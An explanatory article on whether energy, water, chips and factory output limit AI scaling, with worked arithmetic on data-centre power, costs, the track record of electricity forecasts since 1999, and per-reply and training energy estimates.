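# Physical footprint arguments about whether AI scaling can continue: energy, water, chips, factories and shipping

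## How power, water and chips are counted

AI scaling is the growth in the computing power that companies use to train and run AI models. The term covers both single training runs and the whole industry. This computing needs machines that have to be manufactured, shipped, housed, powered and cooled, so people who disagree about the future of AI often argue from physical quantities such as gigawatts, litres, chips, factory output and cargo. A footprint argument uses such a quantity to draw a conclusion about whether scaling can continue.

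Sources disagree about whether electricity will limit AI scaling in the United States. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI, Google and Meta can finance and build data centres faster than the country can build the power plants and transmission lines to supply them. Rob Gramlich, president of the consulting firm Grid Strategies, said utilities move slowly because they must make sure thousands of connected pieces work together, which can take years of study. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI, Ostrovsky (2026) expects demand on a scale the country has not seen since the 1980s but thinks supply will probably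 follow. This is because electricity costs little compared with the chips that use it, so a company that can pay for the chips can probably pay for the power, if necessary by burning gas on its own site.

These arguments are about whether growth will stop, which is a separate question from whether AI's footprint is large or harmful. For example, gas turbines that xAI installed to run its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, sped up scaling but also did local harm. University of Tennessee researchers found that nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates respiratory disease, spiked in nearby neighbourhoods.

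### Power and energy

A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, a unit for the rate at which a site draws electricity. A gigawatt-hour (GWh) is the amount of electricity a site uses when it draws one gigawatt for an hour. A site that draws one gigawatt continuously for a year uses 8,760 GWh, or 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh). Ostrovsky estimates that an average American household uses about 29 kilowatt-hours a day, a steady draw of 1.2 kilowatts, so one gigawatt matches the average draw of about 830,000 households. Ostrovsky also estimates that a short reply from a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours.

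A country can have plenty of gigawatt-hours over a year and still lack gigawatts at a particular place and hour. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) argues mainly that America has enough electricity but has difficulty getting it to the data centres. Comparing annual totals does not reveal that difficulty.

Capacity is the most power a site can draw, and average use is lower. Epoch AI assumes in its cost model that an AI data centre runs at 71% of capacity, the average of four estimates. Epoch's world total of about 30 GW for all AI chips sold through 2025 is a capacity figure. Epoch calculated it from the chips' rated power, so it doesn't directly measure how much electricity they used.

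IT power is what the computing equipment draws, while facility power also includes cooling, lighting and electrical losses. The ratio of facility power to IT power is called power usage effectiveness, or PUE. Peak PUE compares the two capacities and shows how big a power connection the site needs. Average PUE compares the energy used over a year, which determines the electricity bill. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data centre database uses a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers (giant cloud companies such as Google and Amazon) and 1.4 for other operators, unless there is evidence for a different value. Google's average PUE in 2025 was 1.09. Peak values are higher because hot days demand more cooling.

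Estimates that start from the number of chips must also account for the power used by other equipment. Epoch AI does this for Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a server rack that holds 72 Blackwell-generation graphics processing units (GPUs). It calculates that the whole server draws 1.53 times the power of its GPUs, that network switches and other shared equipment multiply that figure by 1.14, and that cooling and losses multiply it by another 1.4. The site's peak demand is therefore 2.44 times the rated power of its GPUs, so multiplying the number of GPUs by their rated watts understates it by more than half.

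Water figures can mislead in a similar way because they may measure either withdrawal or consumption. Withdrawal is all the water a site takes from a source, and consumption is the part that evaporates or otherwise does not return.

### Chips

AI chips differ so much in speed that they are usually counted in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 GPU. Epoch AI calculates this by dividing a chip's peak rate of arithmetic on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, which is 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. In its sales estimates, AMD's MI300X counts as 1.3 H100-equivalents, Nvidia's older A100 as 0.32, and the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, as 0.15. Nvidia sold roughly 550,000 H100s and H200s and 139,000 H20s in the first quarter of 2024, so the H20 made up a fifth of those units but less than 4% of their computing power.

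The H100-equivalent counts arithmetic but ignores memory. Chips that run a finished model often wait for data to arrive from memory, so a chip with faster memory can do more useful work at the same rated arithmetic speed. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic had grown 2.6 times.

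Product names also make chips easy to miscount. Nvidia's GB200 is a "superchip" that contains two B200 GPUs, and an NVL72 rack contains 36 superchips, or 72 GPUs. Epoch finds that when industry sources write "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips", they usually mean 50,000 GPUs. Reading the figure as superchips would double the GPU count, and reading it as racks would multiply the count by 72.

### A data centre with one gigawatt of IT power

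Young Liu, chairman of Foxconn, which builds Nvidia's servers, has described a data center that uses one gigawatt of IT power to run Vera Rubin, the Nvidia generation that began shipping to large customers in 2026. It would hold about 3,557 racks at $9.1 million each and cost up to $47 billion in all, according to Mujtaba in *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. At 72 GPUs a rack, that is about 256,000 GPUs.

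Liu's figure can be checked against the chip's power rating. S&P Global puts a Rubin GPU at up to 2.3 kilowatts, about double a Blackwell. Multiplying that by Epoch's overhead factors of 1.53 for the server and 1.14 for shared equipment gives 4.0 kilowatts of IT power per GPU. One gigawatt then supports 249,000 GPUs in about 3,460 racks, within 3% of Liu's figure. The match is probably a little lucky, since both overhead factors come from Blackwell racks. Still, it suggests that Liu meant IT power, because only about 2,900 racks would fit if the gigawatt also had to cover cooling, at a peak PUE of 1.2.

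Liu's racks account for $32 billion of the $47 billion, and the building, cooling and electrical works presumably take most of the rest. Epoch's estimate is lower, at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for construction. The brokerage Bernstein estimated about $35 billion when Nvidia was quoting $50–60 billion, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). These two figures differ partly because Bernstein priced Blackwell racks at $5.9 million each, while Nvidia was probably anticipating more expensive generations. Estimates can also differ in whether they count IT power or facility power. Epoch's $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power equals about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power for the same site. Epoch AI puts the campus that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, at about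 1.1 GW, $35 billion and 700,000 H100-equivalents in mid-2026.

With 1 GW of IT power, 71% utilisation and an average PUE of 1.14, the site uses about 7.1 TWh of electricity a year (1 GW × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 hours), as much as some 670,000 American households. Its average draw is 0.81 GW, but it needs a connection of 1.2 to 1.4 GW to cover its peak. "A one-gigawatt data centre" might therefore refer to the IT power, the average draw or the size of the connection.

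At Epoch's electricity price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, the annual bill is about $590 million. Liu's estimate was $1.3 billion. Heavier use cannot explain the whole difference. Even at full load all year with a PUE of 1.4, electricity would have to cost 10.6 cents per kilowatt-hour for the bill to reach $1.3 billion, so Liu must have assumed a higher price than Epoch did. Epoch estimates that owning and running the site costs $8.5 billion a year, with the hardware purchase spread over the hardware's working life, and electricity is 7% of that total.

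### Three measures of growth

Writers on both sides quote growth rates for "AI compute", a phrase that covers at least three quantities. The figures below come from Epoch's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, and from Epoch's November estimate of chip capacity.

| Measure | What it counts | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute per frontier training run | Operations in one of the largest runs | 5× since 2020 | 5.2 months |
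| World stock of AI chips | Computing power of all chips sold so far | 2.6× in the latest year | about 9 months |
| Quarterly chip sales | Computing power of the chips sold in one quarter | 2.5× since 2024 | 9 months |

There is less recent evidence for the training figure than for the others. Its 90% confidence interval runs from fourfold to sixfold, and the largest run in Epoch AI's mid-2026 list was still xAI's Grok 4, a July 2025 model, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Leading companies rarely publish these numbers now, and Epoch acknowledges in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that its data on closed models is limited after early 2025.

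The stock of AI chips sold stood at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, three times the level a year earlier. Chips take time to install, so about 16 million were running at that date if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two.

Quarterly sales measure the flow of new chips, and their growth has already slowed once. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter was doubling about every nine months, or growing about 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. It sees some signs of further slowing since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its next generation, Rubin, by the end of its July quarter.

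The stock of chips could keep growing for years after the flow of new chips levels off. If the stock tripled to 20 million in 2025, buyers added about 13 million that year. If they add two and a half times as many in 2026, the stock will reach about 53 million, a 2.7-fold rise. If sales stay at 13 million, the stock will still grow by two thirds, to 33 million, ignoring chips that owners retire. An argument that factories cannot keep increasing their output is therefore about the flow, and does not by itself show that the stock will stop growing.

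Training runs have been able to grow faster than the world's stock of working AI computing power partly because the leading developers started with a small share of it. Epoch estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together held 15–20% of that stock at the end of 2025, which leaves them room to outgrow the industry for a few years, but not indefinitely.

Electricity demand also grows more slowly than computing power, because newer chips do more work per watt. The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. The record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or 2.3-fold a year. The ratio of these yearly factors is 1.4, which agrees with Epoch's separate estimate that AI hardware becomes about 40% more energy-efficient each year. Dividing yearly growth in computing power by 1.4 therefore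 gives a rough estimate of growth in watts. If the computing power of chips sold grows 2.5-fold in a year, the watts they need grow about 1.8-fold.

### What makes a limit bind

A binding limit is the input whose shortage is holding back growth at a given time, so more of any other input would not speed growth. A data centre needs chips, a building and a power connection in roughly fixed proportions. A company with chips for three gigawatts and connections for two can run only two gigawatts, so power is the binding limit and any extra chips would sit unused. If the company then secures two more gigawatts of connections, it has power for four gigawatts but chips for only three, and chips become the binding limit. The binding limit need not be the largest input, and can be as small as a single component from a single supplier.

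The first sign of a shortage is usually a higher price. The hourly cost of renting a GPU rose about 30% in early 2026 as OpenAI and Anthropic rushed to secure computing power, and chip sales kept growing. Higher prices push some buyers to economise or drop out, and make it worthwhile for others to expand supply or turn to substitutes that were too expensive before. Growth stops only if these responses fail or come too late.

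Buyers will tolerate a larger price rise for an input that makes up a small share of the total cost. In the one-gigawatt example, electricity at three times Epoch's price would add about $1.2 billion, or 14%, to a yearly cost of $8.5 billion. Doubling the price of the servers and networks would raise the cost of building the site by more than two thirds. An operator with paying customers can absorb the higher electricity price far more easily, which is why Ostrovsky expects power to follow demand. Operators can already use their own gas turbines instead of waiting for the grid. xAI did this to bring a 140-megawatt data centre into service in 122 days, while a utility may need years just to study and plan.

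Gramlich's point about the pace of utilities still partly holds despite this argument, because paying more helps only as fast as suppliers can respond. If the substitute comes from a factory with a full order book, a higher price determines which buyers get the existing output but doesn't increase that output until the factory expands.

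## Forecasts of computing's electricity use, 1999 to 2026

Electricity can limit AI scaling only if computing needs more than suppliers can provide, so the argument starts from a forecast of computing's electricity use. Such forecasts have a poor record. The most quoted ones from 1999 and 2015 were far too high, and a careful one from 2016 proved too low within two years. All of them multiply an amount of activity, such as internet traffic or servers in use, by the electricity used per unit.

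### The 1999 forecast

In May 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills published "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming" in Forbes. They estimated that the internet used 290 TWh of electricity a year, about 8% of the American total, and that all computing used about 13%. They thought it reasonable to project that half of the grid would power the "digital-Internet economy" within a decade. Mills had worked out the figures for the Greening Earth Society, an offshoot of the Western Fuels Association, a coal-supply cooperative. *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins about the electricity used by the Internet* (Mills and Lovins, 1999) reprints the article with the emails in which Lovins, an energy-efficiency advocate, asked Mills for his sources.

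Mills counted devices and multiplied by the power each drew. He assumed that a PC and its peripherals used 1,000 watts for 12 hours a week, then added web servers, telephone exchanges, routers and the electricity factories use to make the equipment. Huber and Mills gave no calculation in the article for the growth to one half. They pointed out that web traffic was doubling every three months and wrote that demand was outrunning efficiency. If all other electricity use had stayed constant, computing's use would have had to grow almost sevenfold in ten years, or 21% a year, to reach half of the total.

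In *Memo to Skip Laitner of EPA* (Koomey, Kawamoto and colleagues, 1999), Jonathan Koomey, a scientist at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, and four colleagues cut Mills's total of 295 TWh to 36, a factor of eight. The largest item was 72 TWh for mainframes at big internet companies. Mills took his number of mainframes from an industry count that included any computer costing more than $350,000, but he assumed each one drew 125 kilowatts, plus another 125 for cooling. The laboratory's own new supercomputer, one of the most powerful in the world, drew 150 kilowatts. Koomey and colleagues estimated about 13 kilowatts for a typical mainframe with its peripherals, plus half that for cooling, which reduced the 72 TWh to 5.5.

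Mills's second item, 52 TWh for web servers, was based on a survey that counted websites, although one server can host dozens of sites. Koomey and colleagues assumed five sites per server and 0.3 kilowatts per server instead of 1.5, which reduced the estimate to 2.1 TWh. For PCs they used 200 watts, which they thought generous because measurements showed that a processor unit used about 40 watts and a monitor about 90.

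Mills defended the 1,000-watt figure by arguing that many people leave a PC on for 50 hours a week, and that 50 hours at 200 to 300 watts uses about as much electricity as 12 hours at 1,000. The arithmetic is right, but Koomey and colleagues replied that people do other things with a PC in most of those hours, and Mills had set out to count only the internet. They also objected that he treated all internet use as additional, although some of it replaced fax machines, private networks and television.

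The memo addressed only current use, not the growth forecast. Eight months later, *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'* (Koomey 2000) reported a full inventory of American office, telephone and network equipment. Including the electricity used to manufacture it, this equipment accounted for about 3% of the country's electricity use, compared with Mills's estimate of 13%. Growth in electricity sales had also slowed as internet use took off, from 2.6% a year between 1985 and 1995 to 2.1% a year since. By 2010 data centres used about 2% of American electricity, according to slides from NASEO, the association of state energy officials. That figure leaves out PCs and networks, which Huber and Mills had counted, but even several times 2% would be far below the half they had forecast.

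Mills extended the argument to the world's digital systems in *The Cloud Begins With Coal* (2013), which was sponsored by the National Mining Association and a coal-power lobby group.

### Scenarios for 2030 and a flat decade

Anders Andrae and Tomas Edler, of Huawei's Swedish subsidiary, started from a much more accurate estimate than Mills did. In *On Global Electricity Usage of Communication Technology* (2015), they estimated that the world's data centres handled 1,400 exabytes of traffic in 2010 (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes) and used about 0.14 TWh per exabyte, or 196 TWh in total. Later research puts the 2010 total at 194 TWh.

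They then extrapolated three scenarios to 2030. In the middle one, traffic reaches 107,000 exabytes, 76 times the 2010 level. Electricity per exabyte falls by 10% a year until 2021 and by 5% a year after that, because they expected improvements in chips to become harder. That gives 107,000 × 0.14 × 0.9¹¹ × 0.95⁹, or about 2,960 TWh. IIR's *Data centres electricity consumption expected to soar by 2030* gives their published figure as 2,967 TWh, 7.5% of the world's electricity. Data centres' share ranges from 3% to 13% across the three scenarios.

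Journalists more often quoted another number from the paper, 51% of world electricity by 2030. That is the worst case for all communication technology, including televisions, phones, networks and their manufacture. Andrae and Edler called their worst case for data centres "exorbitant" and expected the outcome to fall between their best and middle scenarios. Andrae has since lowered his forecasts, but people still quote the old figures out of context, according to Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication.

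Five years later Masanet, Shehabi, Koomey and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates*, counted the equipment instead. They combined data on the servers, drives and network devices in use with data on how much power each draws. Koomey (2020), in *Our article on changes in data center electricity use from 2010 to 2018*, summarised the result as a 6% rise in electricity use, from 194 TWh in 2010 to 205 TWh in 2018. Over the same years data centre traffic rose 11-fold and installed storage 26-fold. The number of compute instances, a measure of how many applications the world's servers host, rose to 6.5 times its 2010 level.

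The 2015 scenarios underestimated how quickly electricity use per exabyte would fall. If it had fallen by 10% a year, an 11-fold rise in traffic would have taken data centres from 196 TWh to about 930 TWh by 2018, over four times the 205 TWh that Masanet and colleagues found. Reaching 205 TWh required a fall of about 25% a year.

### What offset the growth

Much of the saving came from virtualisation, software that lets several applications share one server. Sharing saves energy because an idle server still draws a lot of power. If a server draws 30% of its maximum when idle and its power rises evenly with load, it draws 37% at 10% load, so five such servers together draw 185%. Moving all five workloads to one server at 50% load cuts the draw to 65%, a saving of almost two thirds. Koomey's figures show this consolidation worldwide, with 6.5 times as many compute instances running on only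 30% more servers.

Servers' energy use per computation also fell by a factor of four, and storage drives' energy use per terabyte fell by a factor of almost ten. Masanet and Lei (2020), in *How much energy do data centers really use?*, also point to the move from companies' own server rooms to large cloud facilities with efficient cooling. Average PUE, which measures cooling and electrical overhead, fell by a quarter.

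Two of these savings have mostly been made already. Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026* points out that AI companies already run their machines in large, efficient facilities, so they can't save energy by moving out of old server rooms. PUE also can't fall below 1. American facilities for AI equipment averaged about 1.145 in 2024, so eliminating all cooling power and electrical losses would cut their electricity use by only 13%.

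Sharing servers more fully saves less energy in training, where researchers assume the machines are already about 80% busy. It may save more in inference, the work of answering users' requests, because operators need enough servers for the busiest hours and many of them sit partly idle the rest of the time. Chips also continue to improve, with computing per watt rising roughly 40% a year.

That is faster than efficiency improved in the 2010s. Between 2010 and 2018, the number of compute instances grew by about 26% a year and the number that each kilowatt-hour could support grew by about 25%, so electricity use rose little. By contrast, the computing power of the world's AI chips grew 2.6-fold in the latest year. Masanet and Lei had warned in 2020 that demand from AI might grow faster than efficiency. According to Koomey's summary, the remaining efficiency savings could absorb one more doubling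 of demand after 2018, which would have taken only three years at the old growth rate.

### The turn upwards

Growth in American data centres' electricity use may have sped up earlier than the world total suggested. Berkeley Lab had found their use nearly flat from 2008 to 2014. It then grew by about 7% a year from 2014 to 2018 and by 18% a year from 2018 to 2023, according to Data Center Dynamics' account of the laboratory's 2024 study. By 2018 it was already higher than in any scenario the laboratory had published in 2016, because the researchers had not foreseen the growth of AI servers. A 7% yearly rise from about 59 TWh adds about 18 TWh in four years, more than the 11 TWh that Masanet and colleagues found for the whole world in eight years. Either use fell elsewhere or one of the estimates is inaccurate.

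The *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024) estimated that American data centers used 176 TWh in 2023 and projected 325–580 TWh for 2028. The International Energy Agency (IEA) applied a similar method to the world, starting from 415 TWh in 2024, as Scientific American reported. The base case in the IEA's *Energy demand from AI* is about 945 TWh in 2030, just under 3% of world electricity, with the United States using 426 TWh of that.

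In Berkeley Lab's June 2026 update, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) multiply the number of machines of each type by their average power draw and the hours in a year, then add cooling and losses. They estimate that data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of American electricity. Growth of 22% in 2025 and 29% in 2026 would bring this to about 234 and then 302 TWh. Their central estimate for 2030 is 649 TWh, within a range of 521–843. These projections assume that shortages of grid power or parts won't prevent operators from running all the expected machines.

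Nobody meters the sector's total electricity use, and the figures for 2025 and 2026 depend partly on projected shipments. McCarthy (2026), in the news site Canary Media, reports that the Energy Institute, an industry body, estimates American data centres used nearly 313 TWh in 2025. That is a third more than the 234 TWh derived from Berkeley Lab's model, so estimates differ even for a year that has ended.

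Assumptions about how heavily servers are used could explain part of such a gap. Smith and colleagues assume that by 2030 inference servers will run at 20% of full intensity on average and draw 20% of their rated power when idle. Such a server averages at most 36% of its rated power (0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 20%), about half the 71% of capacity that Epoch AI assumes for a whole AI data centre. When Smith and colleagues raise both 20% figures to 30%, their 2030 total rises to 782 TWh with the same number of machines.

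| Forecast | What it gave | Outcome or latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Huber and Mills, 1999 | Half of US electricity for computing within a decade | Data centres alone used about 2% in 2010 |
| Andrae and Edler, 2015, middle scenario | 2,967 TWh for the world's data centres in 2030 | 415 TWh in 2024; the IEA expects 945 in 2030 |
| Berkeley Lab, 2016 | Several scenarios for US data centres | Use in 2018 was above all of them |
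| Shehabi and colleagues, 2024 | 325–580 TWh in the US in 2028 | About 302 TWh modelled for 2026; 464 now expected for 2028 |
| IEA, 2025 | 426 TWh in the US in 2030 | Smith and colleagues now expect 649 |

The IEA's forecast for the United States already looks low. Growth from 183 TWh in 2024 to 426 TWh in 2030 is about 15% a year, which would put 2026 at 243 TWh, well below Berkeley Lab's 302 TWh. Other forecasters have also raised their numbers. EPRI, a research institute funded by electric utilities, projects in *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) that data centres will use 9–17% of American electricity by 2030, a range 60% higher than in its earlier scenarios.

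### Two lessons drawn from the record

Lovins (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, writes that investors built hundreds of unneeded power plants after the coal industry's 1999 claims about computing. Lovins thinks the United States is about to repeat the mistake, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Newly opened wholesale electricity markets and cheap gas also drove the earlier boom, so Mills's forecast was at most partly to blame. By May 2025, when Lovins was writing, forecasts had soared, but national electricity use had fallen in 2023 and risen 2% in 2024. Lovins adds that the efficiency of AI roughly quadruples every year.

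Since then the growth has become easier to see. In Berkeley Lab's model, data centres added about 42 TWh in 2025 and 68 TWh in 2026, equal to 1.0% and 1.7% of the country's 2024 electricity use. But Lovins's forecast of their share of national growth has held up fairly well. He expected them to account for about a quarter of the growth in American electricity use for the rest of the decade, when many forecasters said half to three quarters. Smith and colleagues estimate 33% for 2024–2030. Their estimate is that low partly because they use an official forecast in which all other demand grows by 24%, which may be too high.

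Lovins is on firmest ground about local plans. He cites contracts for 40 GW of new data centres in Northern Virginia and requests for another 41 GW in Texas. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centres across the whole country will need about 104 GW of additional grid connections between 2024 and 2030. Unless those two places take more than three quarters of that, many of the projects will arrive late or never. A utility that builds for all of them could leave its other customers with the bill, even if AI keeps growing quickly. Lovins therefore wants regulators to make developers guarantee their power payments. That is an argument about who bears the risk, and it does not imply that electricity will stop AI scaling. (The queue for grid connections raises a separate question about delay.)

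The National Center for Energy Analytics, the think tank where Mills now works, draws the opposite lesson from the dot-com years. In *The Rise of AI*, it argues that the internet bubble's expectations, including the need for physical infrastructure, were eventually "realized and exceeded". This is wrong for electricity, and the same document describes two decades of nearly flat demand before the AI boom. For AI, it forecasts that the United States will need 75–100 GW of new generating capacity by 2030, most of it burning gas.

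This range is reasonable. In Berkeley Lab's central estimate, data centres use 457 TWh more in 2030 than in 2024, and 75 GW of power plants running 70% of the time would produce 460 TWh. But the National Center for Energy Analytics also writes that the new plants would supply as much as 1,000 TWh a year by the early 2030s. Even 100 GW running nonstop would produce only 876 TWh. Data centre use could rise by 1,000 TWh by about 2033 if it kept growing at 21% a year, but supplying that increase would take well over 100 GW.

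Forecasters multiply computing activity by the energy used per unit of activity, and they can overestimate or underestimate electricity use by misjudging either one. Huber and Mills, and then Andrae and Edler, extrapolated activity while holding efficiency fixed or assuming it would improve at a rate that proved much too slow. The opposite error is to extrapolate efficiency while holding activity fixed or assuming it will keep its old pace, as Berkeley Lab's researchers did in 2016 when they missed AI servers. In *New perspectives on internet electricity use in 2030*, Andrae later criticised other researchers for overestimating future savings and for treating past power use as a guide to the next decade.

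At current rates, growth in AI chips' activity alone would raise their electricity demand 2.6-fold a year, and improvement in their efficiency alone would cut it by 29%. Together they give a rise of about 1.9-fold. Lovins's fourfold yearly gain in efficiency, which must include better software as well as better chips, likewise reduces electricity use only if people ask for less than four times as much computing work, and cheaper AI encourages them to ask for more.

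## The energy of a chatbot reply and of a training run

The most often quoted figure for the electricity used by one chatbot reply is 3 watt-hours (Wh), ten times Google's 2009 figure for a web search. Estimates since 2025 put a short reply at about 0.3 Wh. An older claim, that training one AI model emits as much carbon as five cars, came from an estimate that was 88 times too high.

### The 3 watt-hour estimate

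The figure began as an estimate of what OpenAI spent on running ChatGPT. In *The Inference Cost Of Search Disruption* (2023), Dylan Patel and Afzal Ahmad of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis assumed that 13 million people a day each received 15 replies, for a total of 195 million. They also assumed an average of 2,000 tokens per reply (a token is about three quarters of a word), a model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and servers that stood idle half the time. On these assumptions, OpenAI needed 3,617 servers, each with eight of Nvidia's A100 GPUs. At $1 per GPU-hour, the servers cost about $694,000 a day, or 0.36 cents a reply.

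Alex de Vries, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, turned the servers into electricity. De Vries (2023), in *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence*, multiplied them by their maximum power and divided by the number of replies:

3,617 servers × 6.5 kW × 24 hours = 564 MWh a day

564 MWh ÷ 195 million replies = 2.9 Wh per reply

De Vries wrote "at most" 2.9 Wh, since servers rarely draw their maximum.

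Two other numbers seemed to confirm the result, but neither measured the energy use of a commercial chatbot. Alphabet's chairman had said that an exchange with a chatbot would probably cost ten times as much money as a keyword search, and applying that ratio to the 2009 search figure of 0.3 Wh gives 3 Wh. The other number was a measurement of 3.96 Wh per request for BLOOM, an open research model. The BLOOM service handled only 558 requests an hour, one at a time, while commercial services save energy by batching, or running many users' requests through a chip together.

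De Vries also estimated that a Google search with a ChatGPT-like model behind it would use 6.9–8.9 Wh. De Vries got the upper figure by dividing the electricity use of 512,821 servers by 9 billion searches a day, but Patel and Ahmad had calculated that Google would need that many servers to handle 320,000 searches a second, or 27.6 billion a day. Dividing by 27.6 billion gives 2.9 Wh per search, the same as for ChatGPT.

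### Estimates since 2025

Epoch AI redid the calculation for GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, in *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025). Generating a token takes about two arithmetic operations per active parameter, so a 500-token reply from a model with 100 billion active parameters takes 500 × 2 × 100 billion, or 10¹⁴, operations. At peak speed, an H100 GPU can do almost ten times that many in a second, but Epoch assumed it reaches only 10% of that speed, so a reply takes about one second of GPU time. Each H100 needs up to 1,500 watts, including its share of the server and cooling, and Epoch assumed an average of 70% of that, or 1,050 watts. Running at that power for one second uses 0.29 Wh.

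The 10% figure is the least certain of these inputs. Epoch checked it against the price of running Llama 3.1 405B, an open model of known size. If rented H100s ran at full speed, generating a million tokens would cost about 22 cents, but providers charged $3.50 on average. Unless the providers were making large profits, their chips were running far below peak speed.

Three assumptions account for the whole tenfold gap between 2.9 and 0.29 Wh. Patel and Ahmad assumed replies of 2,000 tokens, four times Epoch's 500, and a model with 175 billion parameters, 1.75 times Epoch's 100 billion. De Vries assumed full power, 1.43 times Epoch's 70%. The reply length was probably wrong from the start, because replies in a large collection of chatbot conversations averaged only about 260 tokens. The model size went out of date as companies moved to models that activate only some of their parameters for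 each token. De Vries chose full power deliberately, as an upper bound. The newer chip that Epoch also mentions made no net difference, because Epoch assumed a low speed for it and added cooling, which de Vries had left out.

Google then metered the machines that run its Gemini chatbot. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median text prompt used 0.24 Wh in May 2025. The AI chips used 0.14 Wh of this, the servers' processors and memory 0.06, and idle machines kept ready for busy periods 0.02. Cooling and electrical losses together used another 0.02. The total excludes training, users' own devices and the network outside the data centre. Counting only the AI chips in the most efficient data centres gives 0.10 Wh.

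To find the median, Elsworth and colleagues calculated the average energy per prompt for each of Google's models, ranked the models by that average, and reported the average for the model that handled the middle prompt. A few very long prompts, or prompts to a large but lightly used model, would therefore barely affect the result. They also report that the median fell 33-fold in a year, which implies about 8 Wh in May 2024. That is well above de Vries's estimate for ChatGPT, so several watt-hours per prompt was plausible for at least some chatbots at the time. Some of the fall may have come from a smaller model handling the middle prompt.

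Two other figures from 2025 are close to Google's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 Wh, but he did not say whether a query meant one exchange or a whole conversation, as Mytton points out in *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*. In *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, a Microsoft team (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025) simulated models with more than 200 billion parameters on fully loaded H100 servers and got a median of 0.31 Wh for replies of about 300 tokens. Companies with an interest in a low number produced much of this evidence, but Epoch AI reached a similar result independently.

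Epoch's July 2026 figure of about 0.6 Wh is higher mainly because Ostrovsky includes a share of the energy used to develop the model. By Epoch's 2025 numbers, models comparable to GPT-4o trained at 20–25 megawatts for about three months, using roughly 49 GWh. Spread over nine months of use at a billion messages a day, that adds 0.18 Wh to each message. The final training run accounts for less than a quarter of what companies such as OpenAI spend on computing for research and development. Counting experiments and abandoned models would multiply the 0.18 Wh several times, although more users would lower the amount per message.

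| Estimate | Wh per reply | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| de Vries, 2023 | 2.9 | A 2,000-token ChatGPT reply, with servers at full power. No cooling or training |
| Epoch AI, February 2025 | 0.3 | A 500-token GPT-4o reply, with servers and cooling. No training |
| Elsworth and colleagues, May 2025 | 0.24 | Measured for the median Gemini text prompt, with idle machines and cooling. No training |
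| Oviedo and colleagues, 2025 | 0.31 | A simulated reply of about 300 tokens, with servers and cooling. No training |
| Ostrovsky, July 2026 | 0.6 | A reply to a 100-word message to a free chatbot, with a share of development |

### The "five cars" estimate for training

*Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) estimated the emissions from developing several language models. Its largest figure was 626,155 pounds of carbon dioxide equivalent, about five times the 126,000 pounds an average American car emits over its lifetime, including fuel, which is the source of the "five cars" comparison. The figure was for a neural architecture search, in which software trains thousands of candidate designs to find a better one. Google researchers had used such a search to design a translation model called the Evolved Transformer. The same table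 lists 192 pounds for one ordinary training run of a standard Transformer.

The Google researchers had reported that the search took 979 million training steps. A large Transformer took 84 hours to train for 300,000 steps on eight Nvidia P100 GPUs. At that speed, 979 million steps take 274,120 hours, the figure Strubell and colleagues used. The GPUs and their server drew about 1.5 kilowatts. Multiplying that by the hours, and by a PUE of 1.58 to account for cooling and losses, gives 656 MWh. At the American average of 0.954 pounds of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, that is 626,155 pounds, or 284 tonnes.

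Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, most of them Google employees, knew how the search had actually run. Their *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) reports that it used 200 of Google's TPU chips for 6.8 days, with each chip drawing 208 watts including its share of the server, at a PUE of 1.10. That comes to 7.5 MWh and 3.2 tonnes of CO2 equivalent. Google's *Good News About the Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training* (2022) gives exact figures of 3,223 kilograms for the search and 284,019 kilograms for the earlier estimate, which confirms the factor of 88.

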